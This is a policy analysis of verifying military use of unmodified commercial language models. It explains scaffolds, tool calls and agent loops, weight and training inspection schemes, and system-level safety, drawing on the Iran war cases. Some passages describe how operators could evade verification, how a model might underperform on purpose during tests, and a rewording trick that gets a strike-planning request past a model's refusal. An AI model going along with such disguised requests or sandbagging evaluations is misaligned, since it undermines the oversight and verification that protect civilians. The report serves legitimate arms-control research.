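# Military use of unmodified commercial AI models: what retrieval, tools and agent software add, and what inspecting model weights would miss

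## What a model is, what surrounds it, and what an inspection of weights examines

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers sell access to general-purpose models, and some publish theirs for anyone to download. The same model may draft letters for one customer and write software for another. A military customer can use a model as supplied, without retraining it, and connect it to classified records, sensor feeds, planning software and programs that act on what the model writes.

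An international arms control agreement on military AI would need a way for each side to check the other's conduct. The model is an obvious thing to check because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and exists as a definite set of numbers that an inspector could examine. But inspecting those numbers would reveal military use only if that use changes them, which depends on how the model and the other parts of the system fit together.

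### The model and its weights

The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, called pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A second stage, called post-training, shapes the model for use, partly by rewarding some kinds of output and penalizing others.

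The trained model as its developer supplies it, before a user adds data, tools or further training, is the base model. (Bengio and colleagues keep that term for the product of pre-training alone. The wider sense fits what a military customer receives.)

Running the model reads the weights but does not change them. A language model also retains nothing between requests (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*). A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because other software sends the earlier text along with each new message.

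Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, changes a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. An air force could do the same with its mission reports, and the resulting weights would differ from those it bought. A customer can also adapt a model in several ways that leave the weights unchanged.

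### What surrounds the model

The simplest of these is the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Besides the user's question, a prompt can contain a job description, worked examples, an organization's rules and pages of background. *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine models with search (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the usefulness of modern models to their ability to take on a new task from instructions and examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

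Retrieval software searches a database for records relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use information that was never in its training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they connected a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the text generator together with part of the search component, but they could then update the system's answers by replacing the index with a newer one.

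Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, skipped the further training and put the document that the search returned in front of the existing text. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns each possible next piece of text $x_i$ a probability that depends on the text before it, $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. With retrieval this becomes $p_\theta(x_i \mid [R(x_{<i});\, x_{<i}])$, where $R(x_{<i})$ is the document and the square brackets join the two texts end to end. The output differs because the input differs, while $\theta$ is the same in both expressions. The effect could be large. With retrieval, a model with 6.7 billion weights performed as well as one from the same family with 66 billion. The equation also applies to current models, but the size of the gain may not carry over, because both models are old and small by the standards of 2026.

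Tool calls let a model's output have effects beyond text. The customer's software lists the available operations in the prompt, each with a name, a written description and the details it needs, such as a location or a date. The model can then write a structured request for one of them, and other software carries it out. The tool might be a database query, a route calculator or an order to a drone. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for publishing such lists, so a new tool can connect to existing software without custom work.

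An agent loop is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its tool calls and returns the results until the task is finished. The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. Their main experiments used a Google model with 540 billion weights, which they left unchanged and guided with a few examples in the prompt. With one or two examples, it beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of task instances, by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and 10 on a simulated shopping site. Prompting alone required a capable model, since smaller models did badly on question answering when prompted this way and became good at it only after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples.

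Engineers use the word scaffold for all the software around a model that supplies instructions, data, tools, memory and repeated calls. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the scaffold as the fixed part of an agent outside the model's weights. The choice of scaffold can matter a great deal even when the weights stay the same. Alier Forment and colleagues gave one small software task to several models under seven different scaffolds. One model with 27 billion weights completed the task under all seven, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. This result covers only cost on a single task and leaves open how far a scaffold can raise what a model can do.

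The largest unit is the deployed system, which includes the model, its scaffold, data connections, permissions and human operators. Policy documents often define a system more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter, and Bengio and colleagues contrast GPT-5, a model, with ChatGPT, a system. Those definitions leave out the operators and their permissions, both of which can determine what the software is used for in military settings.

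### One request, step by step

A hypothetical assistant serves the staff of a disaster-relief operation. An officer asks it which shelters will run out of water first and which of them trucks can reach tonight.

1. **Instruction.** The scaffold places the question beneath a set of standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. **Retrieved records.** It searches the operation's database and adds the shelters' head counts and latest delivery reports to the prompt.
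3. **Model output.** The model processes all of this text and produces a tool call: the name of a road-status service and the locations of the two shelters with the least water.
4. **Tool call.** The scaffold checks that the officer's account may use the service, then sends the query. The model has no connection of its own to the road data.
5. **Returned result.** The service reports that a bridge on one route is closed, and the scaffold appends the report to the prompt.
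6. **Next call.** The scaffold sends everything to the model again, from the standing instructions onward. This time the output may be another tool call, perhaps to a route planner, or a final answer for the officer.

Commercial products work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. In its example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's description file. The model outputs a call to a tool that runs commands, with a command to display the file. Codex runs the command, adds the file's contents to the earlier text and calls the model again. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Because the prompt keeps growing, Codex must condense it before it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once.

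According to Bolin, Codex adds a note to the prompt listing the folders the agent may write to and the cases in which it must ask the user first. Codex also confines its own command-running tool to a restricted area of the computer, but tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own restrictions. The permissions are therefore spread over several pieces of software, and an operator can change them without changing the model.

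An accident in the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues suggests how much an agent's performance can depend on its permissions. The researchers had entered a login credential incorrectly in one configuration file, so the code-hosting service refused every call the agent made. The agent finished with the work only partly done, although the log showed the right tools, an ordinary cost and no error. After the researchers corrected the credential, the same model with the same tools completed the task in all three attempts.

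### Two assistants on one model

Suppose a second staff in the same armed force plans air strikes, using the same base model in its own scaffold. An officer asks which aircraft can reach a set of targets before dawn. The scaffold retrieves target records, the model outputs a call to weapons-planning software, the software returns its result, and the loop repeats. These are the same steps the relief staff follows. The table shows what the two assistants share and how they differ.

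| | Relief assistant | Strike-planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical** | | |
| Weights | Base model as supplied | Base model as supplied |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the weights | Same value | Same value |
| **Different** | | |
| Instructions | Get supplies to people in need | Match targets with aircraft and munitions |
| Data | Shelter counts, road closures, stock levels | Target lists, intelligence reports, imagery |
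| Tools | Route planner, supply orders | Weapons-planning software |
| Permissions | Unclassified network | Classified network |
| Users | Logistics staff and civilian agencies | Targeting staff |

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Identical files give the same string, and changing even one number in a file gives a different string.

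The pairing is invented, but the Maven Smart System, a US military data platform, is a close parallel. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*, the military designed the platform for battlefield awareness, logistics in contested areas and targeting, and first used it for hurricane relief in the autumn of 2024. Officials said they used public data as far as they could and kept battlefield data out. C4ISRNET's *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024) lists inputs such as road closures, cellular outages and supply needs, and decisions such as how many truckloads of water to send to an area. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, adds that this was Maven's first use on an unclassified network. DefenseScoop describes a data platform and mentions no language model, so the case is evidence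 only about what surrounds a model. It shows that one platform moved from targeting to relief with a change of data, network and users.

In logistics, too, much of a model's usefulness comes from its connections to data and other software. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and examined what a force could build from ordinary commercial cloud services. They found that the model could summarize a handbook and a mission report well without any military fine-tuning, but concluded that a force would have to integrate it with other tools to manage supply chains and plan routes. Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time, and their low opinion of its reasoning is out of date. Integration is still necessary, because even a stronger model cannot report a closed bridge unless something supplies the road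 data.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes changes to the prompts, memory and tools around a frozen model as typically fast and reversible. An operator could therefore quickly turn the relief assistant into a strike planner and back again without changing the model's fingerprint.

### What a weight inspection would examine

In a weight inspection, another party checks a model's weights, training record or tested abilities apart from any particular deployment. The inspector therefore does not see the instructions, data, tools, permissions or users. If the military function lies in the lower part of the table, what would an inspector learn by examining only the upper part?

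*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a short hash, or fingerprint, of the weights they hold, so that an inspector could confirm that a data center was running the model its owner had declared. Both assistants would pass this check. If one staff had secretly fine-tuned its copy, the fingerprints would differ, but an inspector could not tell from the mismatch alone what the new training was for.

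The training record would be the same for both assistants, with nothing in it about either job. That matters for a restriction on advanced models "specialized for military purposes", which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers as an example of arms control. The paper suggests that negotiators might write this as a limit on data, such as the use of weapons data. A model that nobody has specialized would comply with a rule about training data, whatever its owner later connected it to.

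The inspector would learn more from tests of ability, because a scaffold can only use abilities the model already has. Alier Forment and colleagues point out that an agent that works through ordinary command-line programs relies on knowledge of those programs already in the weights. An inspector could measure such skills and judge whether the model would make a competent planner, but the scores would be the same for the model in the relief assistant.

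Tests of how a model tends to behave are a weaker guide. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticize the common practice of describing a situation to a bare model and asking what it would do. They argue that a questionnaire gives the model a tidy paragraph and a few set answers, whereas the same model inside a scaffold receives a long stream of mixed and partly irrelevant material, and its output triggers real actions. They consider their evidence preliminary and the question open.

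The checks Baker and colleagues describe go beyond inspecting weights because they would also examine the prompts and outputs of a model in use. However, the scheme covers only activities that occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and a planning staff could run its assistant with far less computing power. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out small deployments is a drawback, because it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

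## The case for inspecting the model

Many designs for verifying AI agreements aim to limit how capable models become and leave their use to other rules. Few organizations have the chips to train a leading model, and none can easily hide the work. Inspectors can fingerprint and test the resulting weights, and software built around a model cannot draw out an ability the model lacks. On this view, inspectors should concentrate on training and the models it produces, because everything afterwards costs less, is more widespread and is harder to see.

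### Why training is hard to hide

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem with nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on international inspectors to check how states use them. AI chips pose a similar difficulty because harmful and harmless models need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Inspectors would therefore need to know both who owns the chips and what the chips have computed.

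Ownership of the chips is easier to check, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that one firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features, and three firms make the fast memory the processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center.

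Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which the research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites and located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the scheme to fail if dangerous models come to need less computing power.

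*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The ban's threshold is a little below the computing used to train some models that are already public. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

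### An inspection from start to finish

Today governments can rely only on what developers tell them about how they trained a model. The published designs, most from 2025 and 2026, combine into roughly the following procedure.

Before training starts, the developer commits to a plan. In the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the developer publishes a single hash:

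$$h = H\big(H(\text{design}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $w_0$ is the starting weights, and the double bars join strings end to end. $R$ condenses a large collection into one hash and lets the developer prove later that a particular item belonged to it. Publishing the string commits the developer to the design and the data without revealing either.

During training, the chips log hashes of the weights they hold. Shavit proposed logging them at random moments so that an owner could not swap in false weights just before a scheduled entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of such logging as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away.

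Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If a fraction $q$ of them hold evidence of a forbidden run, a sample of $s$ chips misses all of it with probability $(1-q)^s$. To catch at least one with probability $p$, the inspectors need

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

The fraction $q$ is the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged a hash during the period. Shavit applied a fuller version of this formula to a world with 10 million chips and a forbidden run of $10^{25}$ operations. Catching the run within a month of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, which would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

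After training, the inspector checks that the declared process really produced the weights. The developer supplies a transcript with the settings, the data in order, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector picks a few segments at random. For each one, the inspector loads the recorded weights $W_i$, repeats the next $k$ training steps and compares the result $W'_{i+k}$ with the developer's record:

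$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences between runs. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol of this kind, requires the developer to commit to the intermediate weights before learning which segments the inspector will choose. To protect trade secrets, the re-run would take place in a small data center that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

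This check is not yet secure. Shavit reported that researchers had already forged transcripts that fooled an earlier version of it, and described a provably secure version as an open problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation followed the committed plan without revealing its contents. Devices on the network cables would provide independent evidence of what the chips sent one another. Earlier analysts had estimated that such proofs would require about 500,000 times as much computation as training, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project an overhead of 2–10% and expect a working prototype in about three years. Their design omits two methods that leading developers increasingly rely on: mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, and reinforcement learning, which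 trains a model by rewarding good results.

Once the inspector trusts the record, they can test the model's abilities. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspector wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can prepare the model for them. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests inside protected hardware that executes only a program both sides have agreed on and releases little more than a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI, current versions of the hardware generally cannot handle the largest models and give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chips.

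Once the model is in service, further checks establish that it is still the one the inspector tested. The operator logs inputs and outputs, and the inspector re-runs a sample of them on the declared weights. Chips add numbers in varying order and round as they go, so two honest runs can differ slightly, and a dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are almost always reproducible if the inspector knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handled at once. The rounding errors then serve as a fingerprint of the whole setup. Some weaker methods compare the model's internal calculations with a re-run, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator could write any text and compute matching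 values afterwards.

An operator might also run an undeclared model alongside the declared one. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable into a data center to hash all the traffic, so that the inspector could later demand the originals of randomly chosen records. By the sampling arithmetic above, an inspector who demanded 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one in a thousand.

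The case for inspecting the model depends most on checks on training, which are the least mature part of the procedure. FAR.AI's report describes proof of which model is running as achievable with current methods, but lists assurance about training as a direction for future research. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that intends to cheat will target the weakest check. Strong checks on running models would therefore not make up for weak checks on training.

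### Putting a bound on what scaffolds can add

Supporters of weight inspection can reply that a scaffold the inspector never sees matters only if it raises the system's capabilities above the agreed limit, and that an inspector can estimate in advance how much a scaffold could raise them.

The reply draws on work about testing models before release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) advised evaluators to test a model with the best prompts, tools and scaffolds available and to treat the result as a lower bound. It also advised them to act while the measured capability is still well below the level they consider dangerous, which leaves a "safety buffer" for later improvements. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model, even without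 safeguards, cannot do something harmful. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as finding a flaw in a program. If the concern is a sophisticated attacker, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until no known method promises a large gain.

Let $C(w,s)$ be the performance of weights $w$ with scaffold $s$ on such tasks. Let $S_0$ be the set of scaffolds the inspector tries, $m$ a margin for better ones, and $L$ the limit in the agreement. The model passes if

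$$\max_{s \in S_0} C(w,s) + m \le L$$

Suppose the limit is 80% of the tasks, the best tested scaffold completes 60%, and the margin is 15 points. The model passes because the total, 75%, is below the limit. If an operator later builds a scaffold that completes 85%, the system exceeds the limit even though the weights and their fingerprint have not changed.

To rule this out up to some later date $t$, the margin must cover every scaffold that anyone can build by then, a set we can call $S_t$:

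$$m \ge \max_{s \in S_t} C(w,s) - \max_{s \in S_0} C(w,s)$$

Engineers keep their old scaffolds when they invent new ones, so $S_t$ only grows and the right-hand side never shrinks. But the margin $m$ stays where the inspector set it, so a pass eventually stops being valid, at a time the inspector cannot determine.

For the bound to hold, the test tasks must also resemble the activity that worries the parties, the model must not underperform on purpose, and the operator must not fine-tune the weights afterwards. Goemans and colleagues add that some actors will keep their improvements secret, and that a state may hold data no evaluator has, such as a private list of software flaws. This is a serious problem in the military case. The user's scaffold would include classified records and weapons-planning software that no government would lend to a foreign inspector, so $S_0$ would lack the scaffolds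 that matter.

The required margin might shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports from experience that a more capable model often raised scores by more than a change of scaffold did. It hypothesizes that a strong enough model might work out useful procedures for itself and gain little from a developer's scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted in advance that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model in the comparison gained the most from structured scaffolds.

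An inspector who tries several scaffolds and keeps the best score can also underestimate what the model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on one model and found that the best solved 147 software problems, while the five solved 184 different problems between them. Luck may explain part of the difference, since repeated runs of one scaffold can also solve different problems. Even so, an operator who combined the existing scaffolds well could beat the inspector's best score.

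The premise that a scaffold cannot supply an ability the model lacks is also open to question. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one and greatly raised its scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The stronger model did much of the reasoning in advance and built it into the software, leaving the weaker model only the remaining cases. The system gained an ability that the weaker model's weights still lacked. An operator could use each new generation of models to write scaffolds for the same old model, so progress anywhere in AI can use up the safety margin of a model that passed inspection years earlier.

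Nobody has a good method for choosing $m$. Davidson and colleagues did not know whether later improvements have a ceiling. They cited a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. That builds a margin into the scoring but does not show that the margin is big enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, found one that mentioned a safety buffer but said little about how the company would set its size. Inspectors could choose a very large margin, but then ordinary commercial models would fail, because civilian customers pay for skill at planning and programming. Inspectors could also repeat the tests every few months with the latest scaffolds. That would catch public advances but not secret ones, and by then the model might already be installed on a military network.

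### Ability and use

Most advocates of this approach do not claim it would detect military use. Shavit acknowledged that people can copy finished weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, and that the scheme would miss small training runs and fine-tuning. To police every later use, governments would have to monitor personal computers, which Shavit rejected on ethical grounds. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a given ability forever. They see its purpose as ensuring that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

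The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the training of more capable models but keep existing ones available, so its monitors would first ask whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an old one. Running a strike-planning assistant on an existing model would count as the latter. The traffic records that Cankaya and colleagues propose would cover the prompts, so they could in principle support a rule about use, but others would have to decide which uses to forbid.

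Weight inspection would therefore help with military AI if the parties fear an ability that no permitted model should have, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided. A working limit on that ability would bind armed forces along with everyone else, and nobody would need to look inside a classified system. Inspection would not help if the parties fear strike planning that draws only on ordinary skills.

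## The case for regulating the whole deployed system

People who want rules for deployed systems worry mainly about harm that draws on ordinary skills. They argue that a model is dangerous or harmless only in a particular setting, so rules should cover the whole deployed system. Their arguments come from research on criminal misuse, accident engineering and military surveillance. Little of this work concerns arms control, and some of it applies there better than the rest.

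### Why safety depends on the setting

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary text that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model is not given. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, which would also end legitimate uses such as marketing. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can have the model summarize true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards.

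A strike-planning staff could use the same trick. Its scaffold could change "target" to "delivery point" and "munition" to "cargo" before each request, then change the words back in the answer. The model would then be solving the same kind of problem it solves for a relief staff, at least for routes and timing. Training the model to refuse to plan strikes would not prevent this, so an inspector who confirmed that it refuses would learn little about whether the deployed system could help plan them.

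Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They would still test models, mainly for early warning of what attackers can do.

Engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. System safety, a discipline that Nancy Leveson pioneered, treats safety as a result of how equipment, people and institutions interact. Roel Dobbe introduced Leveson's lessons to AI policy in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and later used them to criticize the first International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

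Dobbe mainly objects that the report confuses safety with reliability, which testers can measure on a model alone. A reliable system can still be unsafe, as when an accurate facial recognition system helps a government persecute a minority. Safety doesn't always require reliability either. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) take a milder position in *From Silos to Systems*, that safety work on the model is important but not sufficient.

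In Leveson's method, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then map who controls what, from regulators and managers down to operators and software, and look for places where control could fail. In an air campaign, one such loss would be a strike on a school. The map would include the people who keep the target database current, the officers who maintain the list of protected buildings, the lawyer who advises the commander, and the team that assesses damage afterwards. A language model would be one component among many. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) favors using the method for AI but treats its usefulness there as an open question, and cautions that any map gives only a partial picture of the system.

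The method also works best when the system's owner wants to prevent the loss and gives the analysts full access. But a state fears a rival's strike planner most when it works exactly as the rival intends, and the state's inspectors would see far less of the system. The engineering literature therefore gives good reason to judge systems as a whole, but less guidance on how an outsider could do it.

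### Evidence from the war in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, turned the question into a public dispute. US forces used Anthropic's model Claude within Maven, the military's main targeting platform. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that on the first day they hit an elementary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Much of the early commentary was about whether Claude had picked the school.

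The historian Kevin Baker argued in *Kill Chain* (2026) that this was the wrong question. The platform's software for detecting targets and combining sensor data is older than large language models, which were added only in late 2024 to summarize documents and answer queries. The error was in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the school building as a military facility years after a wall had separated it from the neighboring base. The school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps. Human reviewers could also have missed the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that they had little reason to doubt the old information unless they compared it with newer satellite photos. A more capable model would have received the same wrong record unless someone had connected it to a current source.

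Other analysts also consider the organization using the system. The defense analyst Vincent Carchidi, in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), describes Claude as a significant but unnecessary addition to the platform and thinks any assessment of a model's capabilities in isolation is incomplete. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia, in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), attribute the strike to human neglect of the intelligence files. They think cuts to the offices that prevent civilian harm probably made this neglect worse. A Pentagon review, still unpublished in late November, reportedly cites outdated intelligence, those staff cuts and reliance on the platform, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

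Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, thought that whether anyone checked the result of a decision afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, put more weight on the software, arguing that so much of the work of combining intelligence now runs through it that a small design flaw can cause outsized problems.

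An older case shows how much can depend on the operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British officers led some shifts in the American-run air operations center, under stricter rules than their US colleagues. Kevin Baker cites a study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, that found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts. The comparison is loose because the shifts may have handled different targets. Still, an inspector who examined only the center's equipment could not have predicted a difference.

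The accounts of the Iran war rest on product demonstrations, press reports and anonymous officials, and they disagree about what Claude did. Kevin Baker describes its role as marginal. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a former Navy intelligence officer, says it helped planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. If Claude's role was marginal, a rule about language models would miss most of the targeting system, and a rule about the deployed system would also have to cover image-recognition software and old databases. If its role was larger, the model matters more, but inspecting its weights would still not reveal what the military was doing with it.

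### The identity argument

During the first week of the Iran war, Olson (2026) pointed out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Claude also helps people write marketing emails and find dinner recipes. The strongest argument for looking beyond the model starts from this overlap between civilian and military uses.

Let $w$ stand for a model's weights and their training history, and $c$ for everything else in the deployed system. Let $I(w)$ be the result of a weight inspection, and let $D$ be the rule that turns the result into a decision to permit or forbid. The relief assistant is $(w, c_1)$ and the strike-planning assistant is $(w, c_2)$. Since neither $I$ nor $D$ takes $c$ as an input, the decision in both cases is

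$$D(I(w))$$

The rule must therefore permit both assistants or forbid both. The targeting staff keeps its planner if the model passes, and the relief staff loses its help with water deliveries if the model fails.

Chance does not change this. An inspector might draw test questions at random, and a model may answer the same question differently on different days. But any result $r$ is then equally probable for both assistants, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds where they were:

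$$\frac{P(\text{strike} \mid r)}{P(\text{relief} \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid \text{strike})}{P(r \mid \text{relief})} \times \frac{P(\text{strike})}{P(\text{relief})} = \frac{P(\text{strike})}{P(\text{relief})}$$

Suppose one in twenty deployments of an unmodified model is used to plan strikes and the rest are used for relief work. An inspector who examines the weights behind one deployment should still estimate a one-in-twenty chance that it is used to plan strikes, because every deployment has the same weights. Better tests of the weights alone cannot improve this estimate.

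The argument fails if the targeting staff's $w$ differs from the relief staff's, as it would if the targeting staff had to fine-tune its model to get useful plans. The difference may then be informative. The argument also fails once the inspector learns anything about $c$, even the location of a copy, since a model on a targeting staff's computers is more likely to plan strikes than one at an aid agency. But an inspector who uses the location is already checking a deployment.

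Both sides in the Iran war appear to have used Claude models. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who was tracking US naval forces and researching weaknesses in ships' systems. The user compiled "targeting handbooks" from public sources, including photo captions and ship transponder data, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran used any of this in an operation. Claude exists in many versions, so the two sides may have used models with different weights. But the Iran-linked user shared a model with ordinary customers, so Anthropic could not have singled out the account by examining weights.

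### Limits on ability

The identity argument proves that weight inspection cannot tell military from civilian use. Limits on base models could still be useful, because the parties might forbid both uses if they consider an ability dangerous enough to give up its civilian benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that many developers block all nude images because a model cannot tell whether the person in a requested intimate image has consented. They consider this restriction worthwhile, but not a refusal to write emails. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to their essay, Cullen (2024) concludes that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

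Supporters of system-level rules can answer that states will not give up civilian models to prevent military use. A limit low enough to stop strike planning would also rule out ordinary commercial models.

The US government's conduct in 2026 suggests how strongly a state might resist such a limit. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the attack on Iran, but the military used it in the strikes anyway, and Olson reported that removing it would take months. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centers in a federal lawsuit by disclosing that it had used Musk's model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran. Both examples come from one government at war, with no rival offering to accept the same limit, so they are weak evidence about what states would concede in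 a treaty.

The objection is most convincing against limits on abilities already for sale. States would give up less by forgoing an ability that no product yet has, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but such a limit would not restrict the strike-planning assistant.

### System-level rules or separate models

People who agree that safety is a property of the whole system propose different remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses, such as email scanners, placed where attackers use a model's output, along with monitoring by the companies that host models. The military counterpart of an email scanner would be closer to air defense than to arms control. Dobbe would set safety requirements for the whole system and derive the model's requirements from them. Dobbe also suggests avoiding general-purpose AI for many safety-critical uses and building something simpler.

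A more drastic proposal is to keep commercial models out of military systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that fear of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has distracted policymakers from intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Almost no model had crossed that line in 2024, so the rule missed the models armed forces were using. Restricting the publication of weights would also do little, because adversaries can use commercial models without holding the weights and can extract some of the training data through ordinary queries.

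Khlaaf and colleagues also write that developers train commercial models on personal information from websites and data brokers, which can help an armed force find and watch people. No known method reliably removes this information from a trained model. An attacker can also plant false or malicious material on the web in the hope that a developer will train on it. Armed forces normally require a record of where every part of a critical system came from, and commercial developers cannot supply one for their data and labor. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. They recommend studying whether armed forces could build their own models, but warn that those would also make errors and leak data.

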